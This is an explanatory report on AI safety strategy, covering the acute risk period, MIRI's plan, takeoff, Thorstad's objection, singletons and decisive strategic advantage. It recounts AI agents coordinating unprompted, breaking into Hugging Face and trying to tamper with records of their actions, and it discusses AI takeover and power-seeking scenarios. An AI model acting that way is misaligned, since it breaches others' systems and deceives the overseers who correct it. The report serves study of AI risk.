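# The acute risk period and decisive strategic advantage in AI safety strategy

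## Background on superintelligence, alignment and the race to build them

The acute risk period and the decisive strategic advantage are two ideas from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. The acute risk period is the time when someone could wipe out or permanently cripple humanity by building AI that nobody can control, and nothing reliably prevents this. A decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a superiority large enough for its holder to dominate the world. Some people in the field have combined the two ideas into a strategy in which a careful developer or government builds powerful AI first, gains such an advantage, and uses it to end the acute risk period. In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California, published a plan centered on ending that period.

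### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Picture one system that could keep a company's accounts, repair its software and draft its contracts, each to the standard of a competent professional. Some people set the bar higher. In 2023 the company behind ChatGPT used the term, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, for systems generally smarter than humans. Today's systems are uneven by either standard. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI now writes most of the code inside the companies that develop it, yet GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. (The authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of its rival Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton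 and Yoshua Bengio.)

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. The chess program Stockfish beats every human player, but only at chess. A superintelligence would have a similar advantage in chemistry, engineering, persuasion and military planning as well. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* defines it in strategic terms, as AI that substantially surpasses humanity in all strategically relevant activities, such as economic, scientific and military ones. As a lower bound, MIRI's *The Problem* describes a hypothetical small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people and never sleep. They would do about two hundred years of thinking each week. MIRI concedes that they could not build things ten thousand times faster, because experiments and construction would still take time.

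An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers intend. A small example of misalignment occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 AI agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest, to work on tests of hacking skill. Chan and colleagues report that, without anyone at OpenAI asking them to, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

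Developers build a modern AI system by running a training procedure that adjusts a very large neural network until its outputs score well, and then they test how it behaves. This means they cannot write the right goal directly into the program. MIRI distinguishes two ways the goal can go wrong. Outer alignment fails when developers choose a goal that turns out badly if a very capable system carries it out to the letter. Inner alignment fails when the system doesn't acquire the chosen goal and instead ends up with a different one that happened to go with good scores during training. MIRI compares this second failure to the human taste for sugar, which once led people to nourishing food and now leads them to junk food. MIRI considers the inner problem the more basic of the two and thinks the field is nowhere near solving it, though many developers are more hopeful.

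An aligned system need not be benevolent. If a dictator's engineers built an AI that did what they intended, it would count as aligned.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) counts a risk as existential if its moral significance matches or exceeds that of extinction. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people but was not an existential catastrophe, because humanity recovered. An engineered virus that left no survivors would be one, and so would a permanent takeover by AI systems, even if they kept some humans alive. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction from AI above 90% if governments do not intervene aggressively and soon, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes the right choices can make the risks very small.

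An intelligence explosion is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress caused by AI itself. Chan and colleagues use the term for when advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. This happens through a feedback loop in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and produce better AI systems, which then form a larger and more skilled research workforce. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI matches expert researchers and costs about as much to run as it does today, a single leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ.

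Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Economists express this with *r*, the returns to research effort, which is roughly the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time research effort doubles. Under full automation, more efficient software also means more researchers, so if *r* is above 1, each doubling of the workforce leads to more than another doubling, and progress accelerates. If *r* is exactly 1, the pace holds steady, and if it is below 1, progress slows. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

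That condition is very uncertain. The estimates come from limited historical data, and they assume that AI already does all of the research. Shortages of computing power for experiments or of training data could slow the loop, as could a few tasks that only humans can do. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level an explosion would need, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

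Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It could take days or weeks (a fast takeoff) or years (a slow one). The program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing far better than any human in three days, and a fast takeoff would be something like that in every field at once. A slow takeoff would feel more like the past few years of chatbots, with a better model every few months and some time between releases for companies to adapt and legislators to debate. OpenAI said in 2023 that it preferred a gradual transition for this reason. Training a leading model can currently take three months or more, which is an obstacle to the very fastest scenarios, although developers may find ways to keep improving a model they have already trained.

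The speed of takeoff matters a great deal for the strategy because it affects how much a developer gains from being ahead. A three-month lead would give a developer little advantage in a takeoff lasting five years, but if takeoff lasted three weeks, that developer could have a superintelligence before any rival's takeoff had begun.

### Why one aligned system is not enough

If one company solves alignment for its own system, that does not align the systems other companies build. Those companies would still have the same computers, many of the same ideas and perhaps none of the same caution. Publishing the method would help only with developers who were willing to use it, and some would be tempted to skip it if it required extra time or money.

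MIRI points out that if a cautious project discovers that its system is dangerous and halts, incautious projects can still carry on. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei runs one of these companies and has reasons to stress how close the race is, but if his estimates are even roughly right, one company's decision to abstain would delay a given capability by only months.

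So something has to restrain the other developers or protect against what they release. It could be a law, a treaty, or better defences. The strategy this report examines relies on the power of whoever builds superintelligence first.

### Who is building frontier AI in late 2026

A small number of companies build frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time. The three large American contenders are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In early December 2026, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the latest frontier model, though he still mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Elbadil's Arabic news report *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026) listed Google's Gemini 4 Neon among November's models, along with the newest OpenAI and Anthropic releases and V4.1-Flash from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Meta and the Chinese firm Alibaba have also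 declared superintelligence or AGI to be a goal.

Anthropic's share listing on 19 November raised $81.3 billion and was the largest in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Eleven days later, Amodei called for a slower pace. He disclosed that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities, by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company wanted time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei still rejected a full halt as "infeasible and undesirable".

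The same day, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took a similar double position in *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people while calling it imperative to keep building smarter AI. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company cited the competitive disadvantage caused by that pause as a reason for common standards, under which a cautious company would not fall behind its competitors.

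It is hard for outsiders to tell how much the companies have slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic is the only source for both the original training date and the new one, and that it kept releasing products in the meantime, including two new models on 9 November. The article accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic also described one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The companies' behaviour is consistent with a sincere wish to slow down that none of them will act on very far alone, but also with a wish for good publicity.

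### The strategy in four steps

The strategy of ending the danger by winning runs as follows.

1. Dangerous AI becomes buildable. Developers learn to make AI powerful enough to cause an existential catastrophe if it is unaligned.
2. Someone will eventually build it carelessly, through haste, error or indifference, unless something stops them.
3. A careful actor gets there first, with an aligned system and an advantage too large for its rivals to overcome.
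4. That actor uses its advantage to end the danger, for instance by preventing every other project from building an unaligned superintelligence.

Informed people dispute every one of these steps. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. Adherents of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without causing extinction or letting one actor prevail over all others, so in their view the strategy fails at the start. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" accept that superintelligence would be immensely powerful but expect humanity to lose control of it, whoever builds it. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" expect the first builder to keep control of it and gain overwhelming power.

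The four steps depend on a mixture of the last two views. Alignment has to be hard enough that a careless developer would get it catastrophically wrong, but easy enough that a careful developer could get it right in a hurry. Both can be true, but the range of difficulty that allows this may be narrow. MIRI now thinks the careful developer would fail too. It wants a worldwide ban on building superintelligence until researchers know how to align it, and it rejects the idea that it is enough for the "right" people to build it before the "wrong" ones.

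The claim that someone will eventually be careless assumes that rules will fail to prevent it. An effective ban would remove the need for anyone to win the race. So would the binding safety law that Amodei wants, if it covered every developer who mattered, including those outside the United States.

A lead of a few months looks small, but Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could let a state turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. They also accept that the technology might spread to others quickly enough to preserve the existing checks on power.

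Few AI companies publicly defend seeking dominance over their rivals. In a statement quoted in Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*, OpenAI says it wants many firms to succeed and opposes a race with a sole winner. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes Anthropic describing its work as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. This position accepts much of the reasoning about careless rivals but does not come close to calling for dominance over them. According to Amadori and colleagues' account of the dominance doctrine, an actor pursuing dominance could stop other countries' AI programs by threats or military force. Some of the doctrine's proponents hope to avoid both by having a coalition of democracies aligned with the United States stay ahead and use its position to press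 other states, through diplomacy, into a non-proliferation regime for AI. Amadori and colleagues add that it is unclear whether even a winning state would remain stable at home.

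## What the acute risk period is

MIRI explained the acute risk period in December 2017, in the middle of an appeal for donations. MIRI (2017) started from the outcome it wanted, a good long-run future, and asked what would most likely have come just before it. It then asked the same about that earlier stage, and carried on until it reached something that people could already work on. This gave eight steps, which run backwards in time:

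1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future would be and brings it about. MIRI thinks nobody can say much about that future yet, and that anyone who rushes to make one version of it permanent will probably make catastrophic mistakes.
2. Before that, humanity needs a stable period in which people can improve their judgment, learn more, and solve alignment for AI systems that act entirely on their own.
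3. Before the stable period can start, the acute risk period has to end. While AGI threatens catastrophe within decades, people have to act under time pressure, and MIRI expects irreversible decisions under that pressure to go very badly.
4. To end it, someone has to use a technology that reduces the risk. MIRI thought several future technologies could do this but did not list them.
5. The likeliest way to get such a technology in time is to have AGI develop it, by giving the AGI a small set of specific science and engineering tasks.
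6. Someone therefore has to build an aligned AGI that can do those tasks and as little else as possible.
7. The builder needs a large enough lead to spend a long time on safety, and has to understand in detail how each part of its system solves problems.
8. That understanding is only realistic if leading researchers have already steered toward kinds of AI that are easy to understand and align. MIRI expected most other kinds to need years of extra work before anyone could align them.

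In this line of reasoning, the purpose of ending the acute risk period is to make it safe for humanity to take its time deciding what a good future looks like. The people who end the period don't need to know the answer themselves.

MIRI said the project in step 7 would need tight security, unpublished research, ample resources, trustworthy leaders and a commitment to the common good, and it did not believe that any project in 2017 met all of these conditions. Rob Bensinger of MIRI later explained that "trustworthy" meant that everyone in the chain of command would have to understand how dangerous the work was, and that managers without technical expertise could not block the technical leaders from deleting the code or abandoning the project if they needed to.

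Bensinger's *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* corrected two misreadings of the list. At least two people had taken the eight steps for MIRI's own plan, but MIRI was working only on step 8 and was not trying to build AGI. The list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well; it did not predict that they would. Others had read "minimal aligned AGI", MIRI's name for the system in step 6, as "minimally aligned AGI", and thought MIRI was telling developers to do as little safety work as possible. Bensinger replied that developers should make alignment their top priority and also keep the system's abilities to a minimum, because every extra ability is one more thing that can go wrong. A good design would still fail safely if the system turned out much smarter than its builders intended.

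### When the period starts

MIRI did not give the period a starting date. In step 3 it describes a world where AGI carries a significant chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the next few decades. On this broad reading, the period had already begun in 2017, if MIRI was right about the chance. It is enough that someone may soon be able to build AGI and that nothing would reliably stop them, even if nobody can build it yet.

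Bensinger has since described the period more narrowly, as one in which someone might destroy the world as soon as they figure out how to build AGI, or as soon as computers become powerful enough to run it. On this reading, the period starts when someone can build AGI.

The early history of nuclear weapons illustrates the difference between the wide and narrow readings. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and around that time physicists in several countries could see that this might lead to a bomb. On a wide reading, the period of nuclear danger began then, while on a narrow reading it began in July 1945, when the United States tested the first atomic bomb.

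LessWrong's *Acute Risk Period*, a short wiki entry on a forum where much of this debate takes place, uses the term even more broadly, for any time when it is possible to destroy civilization, whether with AI or by nuclear war. That period began in the twentieth century and would last until people had spread so far across the stars that no single act could kill everyone. This definition is so broad that a safe solution to AI would not end the period.

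Some of the disagreement between the wide and narrow readings is only about words. If governments enforced a worldwide ban on superintelligence tomorrow, someone using the wide reading would say they had ended the acute risk period, while someone using the narrow one would say they had kept it from starting. But AGI may be the wrong threshold for the narrow reading to use. A system too limited in other areas to count as AGI could still be good enough at biology to design a terrible virus, and an AGI no better than a competent professional might be unable to overpower anyone if only a few copies were running.

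Several incidents in 2026 bear on whether the period has begun. AI agents got into outside computer systems without authorization, including at Hugging Face. OpenAI and at least one other developer were involved. On the wide reading, these incidents are evidence of danger, especially since developers learned of some of them only afterwards. The developers had safety teams, so there is little reason to expect a careless developer to do better.

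However, the incidents don't show that the period has begun in the narrow sense. Breaking into a company's servers is far from killing everyone or seizing permanent control, and the developers could still shut their agents down. The agents also ran on models that fall short of AGI by the usual definition. No one can estimate a yearly probability of catastrophe from these incidents. Aviation regulators learn from near misses partly because they have decades of records of both near misses and crashes. AI has no comparable record because the catastrophe in question has never happened.

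### What would end it

The acute risk period ends when the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI falls to a low level and stays there. The yearly risk is the chance that the catastrophe happens within the next twelve months, given that it hasn't happened already.

The risk could fall in three ways. Dangerous AI could become impossible to build, for example if governments tracked every large cluster of advanced chips and could shut any of them down. Every capable developer could choose not to build it, either to obey a treaty or because they believed that building it would be suicidal. Or people might still build dangerous systems, but defences would hold against them because vital software no longer had exploitable flaws and hospitals could contain a new disease within days.

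Humanity's protection against smallpox combines all three. Only two laboratories hold official stocks of the virus, most states have signed a treaty against biological weapons, and several governments keep vaccine in storage. None of these measures is perfect, but an attacker would have to get past all of them.

The fall in risk also has to last. A developer that stops training for six weeks lowers the risk for about six weeks. A dictator who banned all AI research would lower it for longer, but if his successor lifted the ban, the risk would return, and computers might be faster by then.

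One developer can do little to lower the total risk by making only its own system safe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five projects are building powerful AI and that each independently has a 2% chance per year of causing an existential catastrophe. The chance of getting through one year without a catastrophe is 0.98^5, or about 90%. Over ten years it falls to 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the risk over the decade is about 64%. If one project eliminated its own risk, the other four would still pose a risk of about 55% over the decade.

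Now suppose one of the five projects becomes perfectly safe. The other four still carry a combined risk of about 55% over ten years, only nine percentage points lower than the total for all five. If the safe project also eliminated the other four projects' risk after three years, the ten-year total would be about 22%. A treaty that did the same on the same date would reduce the risk by the same amount.

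These results depend heavily on the assumption that the projects' risks are independent. They would not be independent if all five projects used the same training method and it had a hidden flaw. In the extreme case, a single 2% yearly chance covers all five projects together, and the risk over ten years is only about 18%. But making one project safe would then not reduce the risk, because any of the others could still cause the catastrophe.

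People may also be unsure how dangerous the technology is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is easy and no project poses any danger, and a 50% chance that each project carries a 4% yearly risk. The average yearly risk per project is still 2%, but the ten-year total is about 44% instead of 64%. If humanity survived the decade, the probability that alignment had been easy all along would rise from 50% to about 89%. So people could come to think that the danger had passed without anyone acting to end it, though they might simply have been lucky.

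### Older and neighbouring ideas

The idea that civilization must get through a dangerous period to reach safety is older than AI safety. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilizations on many planets discovering science and, "in a flash", inventing things that could destroy them. Some would set limits on what they did and survive this "time of perils", while others would perish. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that people now live at the hinge of history, a time with unusual influence over everything that comes after. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) credit Sagan, Parfit and the philosopher Toby Ord with the claim that civilization is in a once-in-history period in which it will either secure stability or perish.

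The time of perils is a broader idea than the acute risk period. It includes risks from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and climate change, and people who defend the idea often expect the period to last for centuries. The acute risk period could end while the time of perils continued, if the world had AI under control but a laboratory accident could still cause a lethal pandemic.

Ord calls what lies beyond the perils existential security, which he defines as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low" (quoted in *What is existential security*, which collects the main passages from his book *The Precipice*). He considers zero risk impossible, but existential security requires more than one century of low risk. If the risk settled at 1% per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average, only 5% of the time it has existed so far. If the risk started at 1%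 and fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

Ord's plan for humanity follows the same order as MIRI's. Humanity first reaches existential security, then works out what it wants during a "long reflection", and only then tries to achieve it. MIRI's stable period serves roughly the same purpose as the long reflection, although Bensinger thinks it could be far shorter than Ord suggests.

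In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, proposed a different marker, the point of no return. This is the day when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it by much. It could come years before a superhuman system exists. For example, AI persuasion tools might wreck public debate so badly that no government could agree on a response, or so much money might depend on AI that slowing it down became politically impossible.

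A good reason to prefer the wide reading when making plans is that the point of no return may come before the narrow period starts. Someone using the narrow reading could conclude that the acute risk period hasn't begun and that there is still time to wait.

### Thorstad's objection

Much of the importance people attach to ending the period comes from an argument about the size of the future. Parfit asked readers to compare a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone. He thought the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed, perhaps over billions of years. Some philosophers conclude that even a small reduction in existential risk has astronomical value and matters far more than, say, fighting poverty.

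The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that believing in high risk makes this conclusion harder to defend. He begins with a simple model of Ord's, in which every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is nearly a thousand centuries' worth of value if the risk is 0.1% per century and four centuries' worth if it is 20%.

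In the model, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* has a benefit of *f* times *v*, so even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one extra century. The people who survive still face a 20% risk in each later century, and a catastrophe will probably happen before long.

Thorstad thinks the best escape is to assume that humanity is in a time of perils and that the risk will drop sharply once it is over. *Charting the precipice*, an analysis of how to choose among charitable causes, examines a case for prioritizing existential risk that rests on this assumption. Thorstad shows that, for the assumption to help, the perils must be short and the later risk must be very low. He considers a 20% risk per century during the perils and an action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%. If the perils last two centuries and the later risk is 0.01% per century, the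 action is worth 160 centuries of human life. Its value falls to 16 centuries if the later risk is 0.1%, and to 1.6 if the later risk is 1%. Longer perils also greatly reduce the value. If they last twenty centuries and the later risk is 0.01%, the action is worth only 3 centuries.

Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One will be safe if she survives the weekend, so it makes sense for her to spend almost everything she has on surviving it. The other must survive a whole year before he is safe. He is almost certain to die whatever he does, so he might do better to enjoy the time he has left.

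Pessimists need to explain why the risk would fall, because they think it is high now due to powerful technology, and future technology will presumably be more powerful still. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, goes through the usual explanations and finds them weak. Humanity might grow wiser, but nobody has explained how this would reduce the risk as much as the argument needs. A government of all nations would have at most about twenty times as many people to care about as the government of a large country has now, which is a real gain but far too small. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but Ord puts the total natural risk at about one in ten thousand this century, compared with one in six for all existential risks. Pessimists are worried about AI and engineered diseases, and it isn't clear that settling other planets would protect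 people from either.

Thorstad takes economic growth most seriously as an answer. In a 2020 model, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies get less out of further consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety until the risk falls toward zero. Thorstad objects that the risk in this model comes from consumption, while the dangers that worry pessimists come from technology, and that real societies may not spend so sensibly. In a later version that starts from technology, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster progress usually lowers the total risk, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology and becomes rich enough to pay for safety sooner. They make exceptions for extreme policy failures and for cases where faster progress itself adds to the danger. An AI race in which developers skip safety tests to save time could easily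 fall under both.

Thorstad's objection doesn't refute the idea of an acute risk period. He explicitly sets aside the argument that AI could end the perils, including Bostrom's suggestion that a single entity could gain control of civilization and manage its existential risks. Bostrom's suggestion is close to what the strategy of winning the race proposes. The acute risk period from AI may also last only years or decades, so it could easily meet Thorstad's condition that the dangerous period be short.

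Whether a risk recurs every year also matters. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish a state risk, which people face for as long as they stay in a dangerous situation, from a transition risk, which they face when they move to a new situation. Nuclear war is mostly a state risk, because the danger continues for as long as the missiles exist. If the danger from superintelligence lies mostly in building it for the first time, it is a transition risk, and humanity would not face it again every century.

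The risk that remains afterwards is the hardest part of the objection to answer. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in ten from unaligned AI, and at between 8% and 9% from other human-made dangers. If the AI risk disappeared but the other risks continued at the same rate forever, the future would be worth only about eleven centuries under the simple model. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, counts ignoring this background risk as a common error, along with claiming that an action reduces humanity's total risk over all time when it lowers the risk only in the near future.

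Defenders can reply that the risk doesn't have to drop to almost nothing at once. In Ord's example it starts at 1% per century and keeps falling, so the value of the future is not capped as it is in Thorstad's model. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't explain what would keep the risk falling for thousands of years. A superintelligence that helped prevent pandemics and nuclear wars might. If so, the AI would have to do much more than the few narrow tasks in MIRI's fifth step, or people in the stable period would have to deal with the remaining dangers themselves.

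Thorstad's argument is about whether reducing the risk is astronomically valuable. Even if it isn't, reducing the risk and ending the period can still be very valuable for a more ordinary reason. If the risk over the next ten years were anywhere near 64%, or even a tenth of that, most people alive would want someone to reduce it for their own sake and their children's.

### Danger without an acute phase

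Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues raised a different objection in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think humanity could lose control of its future without the kind of event MIRI describes, in which someone builds the wrong system and catastrophe follows.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems took over most of this work, institutions would have less reason to do what people wanted. A government that drew nearly all its revenue from automated companies could ignore its voters, much as some governments that live on oil revenue do now. Its officials would also rely on AI for advice, as would the journalists who were supposed to scrutinize them. Each step might look sensible at the time, but people might end up unable to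 protect even their basic interests.

This could happen even if every AI system were aligned with its owner, so a power that stopped everyone else from building an unaligned superintelligence would not prevent this outcome. There might also be no sharp peak of danger to get past.

One reply is that a slow danger gives people time to notice it and respond. Voters could tax automated companies or reserve certain decisions for humans. People could also ask their own aligned AI systems whether they were losing influence and what to do about it. These are reasonable hopes, but they depend on people still having enough power to act. A company that keeps its human staff on principle may lose its market to a competitor that doesn't, even if everyone involved can foresee the result. The process may also become irreversible long before anyone feels powerless.

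A better reply is that both dangers may be real. Someone could still build an unaligned superintelligence while gradual disempowerment was under way, so humanity would still have to end the acute risk period. It would then have to deal with gradual disempowerment during the stable period. That would make MIRI's second step much harder than it sounds, because the people meant to spend that time thinking about the future would also have to keep the power to decide it.

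How the acute risk period ends would then matter a great deal. If one government ended the period using AI systems that also did most of the government's work and fought its wars, that government would need its own citizens very little.

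## What a decisive strategic advantage is

A government or company that wanted to end the acute risk period alone would need enormous power over everyone else, including developers protected by foreign armies. In chapter 5 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination.

The words "and other" mean that money, territory, spies and allies also count. An actor with only slightly better weapons could therefore have a decisive strategic advantage if enough people were willing to fight on its side.

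Whether a technology gives someone a decisive strategic advantage depends on what everyone else has at the time. The EA Forum wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A dozen armed helicopters, with fuel and spare parts, would have terrified any army then, but many countries now own more than a dozen. An advantage in AI could also be short-lived. A system that could break into every military network in 2026 might achieve little in 2030 if everyone else had used similar systems to repair their software.

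An actor can have a decisive strategic advantage without using it. A company that could take over the world but deletes its model instead had the advantage until then. It is less clear how likely success has to be. Someone with a 60% chance of conquering the world and a 40% chance of dying in the attempt certainly has a dangerous amount of power, but it seems too strong to say they have enough to conquer the world.

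The holder could be an AI system, a company, a state or a coalition, and need not be whoever built the technology. The United States, Britain and Canada developed the atomic bomb together, with specialists from across Europe, but Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* notes that the United States controlled the weapons by the time they were used in the Pacific war. If a company builds superintelligence, its government could similarly take control of it. In *Superintelligence 7*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter, Katja Grace (2014) found it plausible that the United States could have dominated the world with its first bombs, but thought that any small group within the project would have found it hard to do the same.

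### The singleton

Bostrom connects a decisive strategic advantage to his older idea of a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and who gets which territory.

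A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligence too powerful for anyone to thwart. Bostrom also includes a world without a central government, if everyone follows a shared moral code that tells them to favour those who obey it and they can enforce it well enough. A superintelligent singleton might enforce a few background rules so discreetly that people hardly noticed it in daily life. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

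These arrangements can all solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. Two states in an arms race may both prefer to stop, but neither wants to stop first, and no higher authority can make them both stop. A singleton could, and if it applied the same power to AI development, it could end the acute risk period.

Someone with a decisive strategic advantage could use it to create a singleton, but a singleton can also form without one. Support for it might build slowly, or quickly after a disaster. Bostrom notes that both the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of world wars. He wants a good singleton partly to stop a state, an elite group or an individual from gaining a decisive technological advantage and using it to harm everyone else. He thinks a singleton established beforehand could share the benefits more fairly.

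Bostrom also warns that a bad singleton would be hard to escape or correct. When one country adopts a ruinous economic system today, its people can emigrate, its competitors can overtake it, and its reformers can point to neighbours who do better. None of these remedies would exist under a singleton that governed everyone, and a bad one with good enough surveillance might last forever. He still thought it more likely than not that a singleton of some kind would eventually form.

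### Why a human holder might hold back

A state could have a decisive strategic advantage and choose not to use it to form a singleton. Bostrom gives several reasons why a state might do this, which Ben Walker recounts in Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*.

People are usually averse to risk. Few would bet everything they own on a coin toss that might double it, and states rarely risk all their territory to gain a little more. Suppose a state controls a tenth of the world's resources and can gamble for the rest, but loses everything if it fails. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would take the gamble at any chance of success above 10%. Leaders who felt that keeping their tenth was already 95% as good as ruling the world would take it only if the chance were above 95%.

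Human groups also have to worry about internal conflict. If 60% of a country joins forces to disenfranchise the other 40%, a faction within the 60% may later turn on its allies. An AI with one set of goals might not have this problem. Many leaders would also refuse to start a war of conquest because of the deaths, the expense and the loss of public support.

Bostrom's contrast between humans and AI is reasonable but not conclusive. Training might not produce an AI that is indifferent to risk. Developers also run many copies of their systems, and these copies would have to cooperate, although the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 cooperated without anyone asking them to. The contrast also depends on how hard a takeover would be. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* points out that classic arguments about AI risk rely on the assumption that AI could take over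 the world very easily and in many different ways. If a takeover would be difficult, even an AI with no moral limits would have to consider whether the attempt is worth it.

People may show less restraint with an advantage they could use safely and without bloodshed. Walker imagines a state that could safely disarm every other country without killing anyone or damaging anything. The moral objections to a bloody war would not apply, and risk aversion would hardly matter because the chance of failure would be small. So the restraint people showed with nuclear weapons is poor evidence of what they would do with such an advantage.

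### Weaker kinds of power

Destroying the world takes less power than ruling it. A group that released a sufficiently lethal virus could kill most of humanity without governing anyone, and might die of the virus itself. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) therefore introduced the term "major strategic advantage" for advantages large enough to put human society at risk of catastrophe. One of its examples is an AI that acts too early and launches a plan that kills hundreds of millions of people. Such an AI might only want more freedom to act and protection against takeover attempts by stronger AIs, rather than control of the world.

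This is a problem for the strategy of ending the danger by winning the race. A careless developer's AI could do terrible harm with only a major strategic advantage, but a careful developer would need something much closer to a decisive one to stop everyone else by force. There could therefore be years in which AI is able to cause a catastrophe and nobody has enough power to ensure that it doesn't.

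A military advantage over one rival is also not enough for a decisive strategic advantage. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage", and asks whether the free world can keep its lead over authoritarian powers, China above all. A country that could defeat China, however, might still be unable to control what happens in every other capable country. In 1991 a US-led coalition defeated Iraq's army in about six weeks, but the victory didn't give it control over what India or France built.

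Some people use the term more strictly than Bostrom does. In the dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, the first builder of superintelligence could neutralize everyone else's defences with little loss or risk to itself. Bostrom's definition has no such condition, so it would include a conquest of the world that killed half of the victor's own people.

Economic leadership is weaker still. Participants in Grace's reading group discussed how much more productive a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become to outcompete the rest of the world. They considered a 10,000-fold increase, which would make the team worth about $10 trillion a year. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that this was only a modest fraction of world output, and that after a 1,000-fold increase the team would be smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant objected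 that the team wouldn't need most of the economy if it could control the right parts, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or if it could steal faster than the world economy grew. Christiano thought a dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with stealing everyone else's.

That seems right for any company that depends on a government to protect its buildings. Frontier developers have valuable products and, at times, the best AI in the world, but their data centres are in known locations and need protection. A company could escape this dependence if its AI made a sudden jump that nobody else noticed in time, which is the exception Christiano allowed for. The likelihood of such a jump depends on whether Bostrom's argument about front-runners is right, which is a separate question from what the term means.

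### Pimpale's working definition

World domination is hard to test for because nobody has ever achieved it, so Govind Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a more practical standard. An actor has the advantage if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing technology stronger than its own, while continuing its own development. Pimpale expects takeoff to last months or years, and reasons that an actor who could permanently hold everyone else back while advancing would eventually dominate the world.

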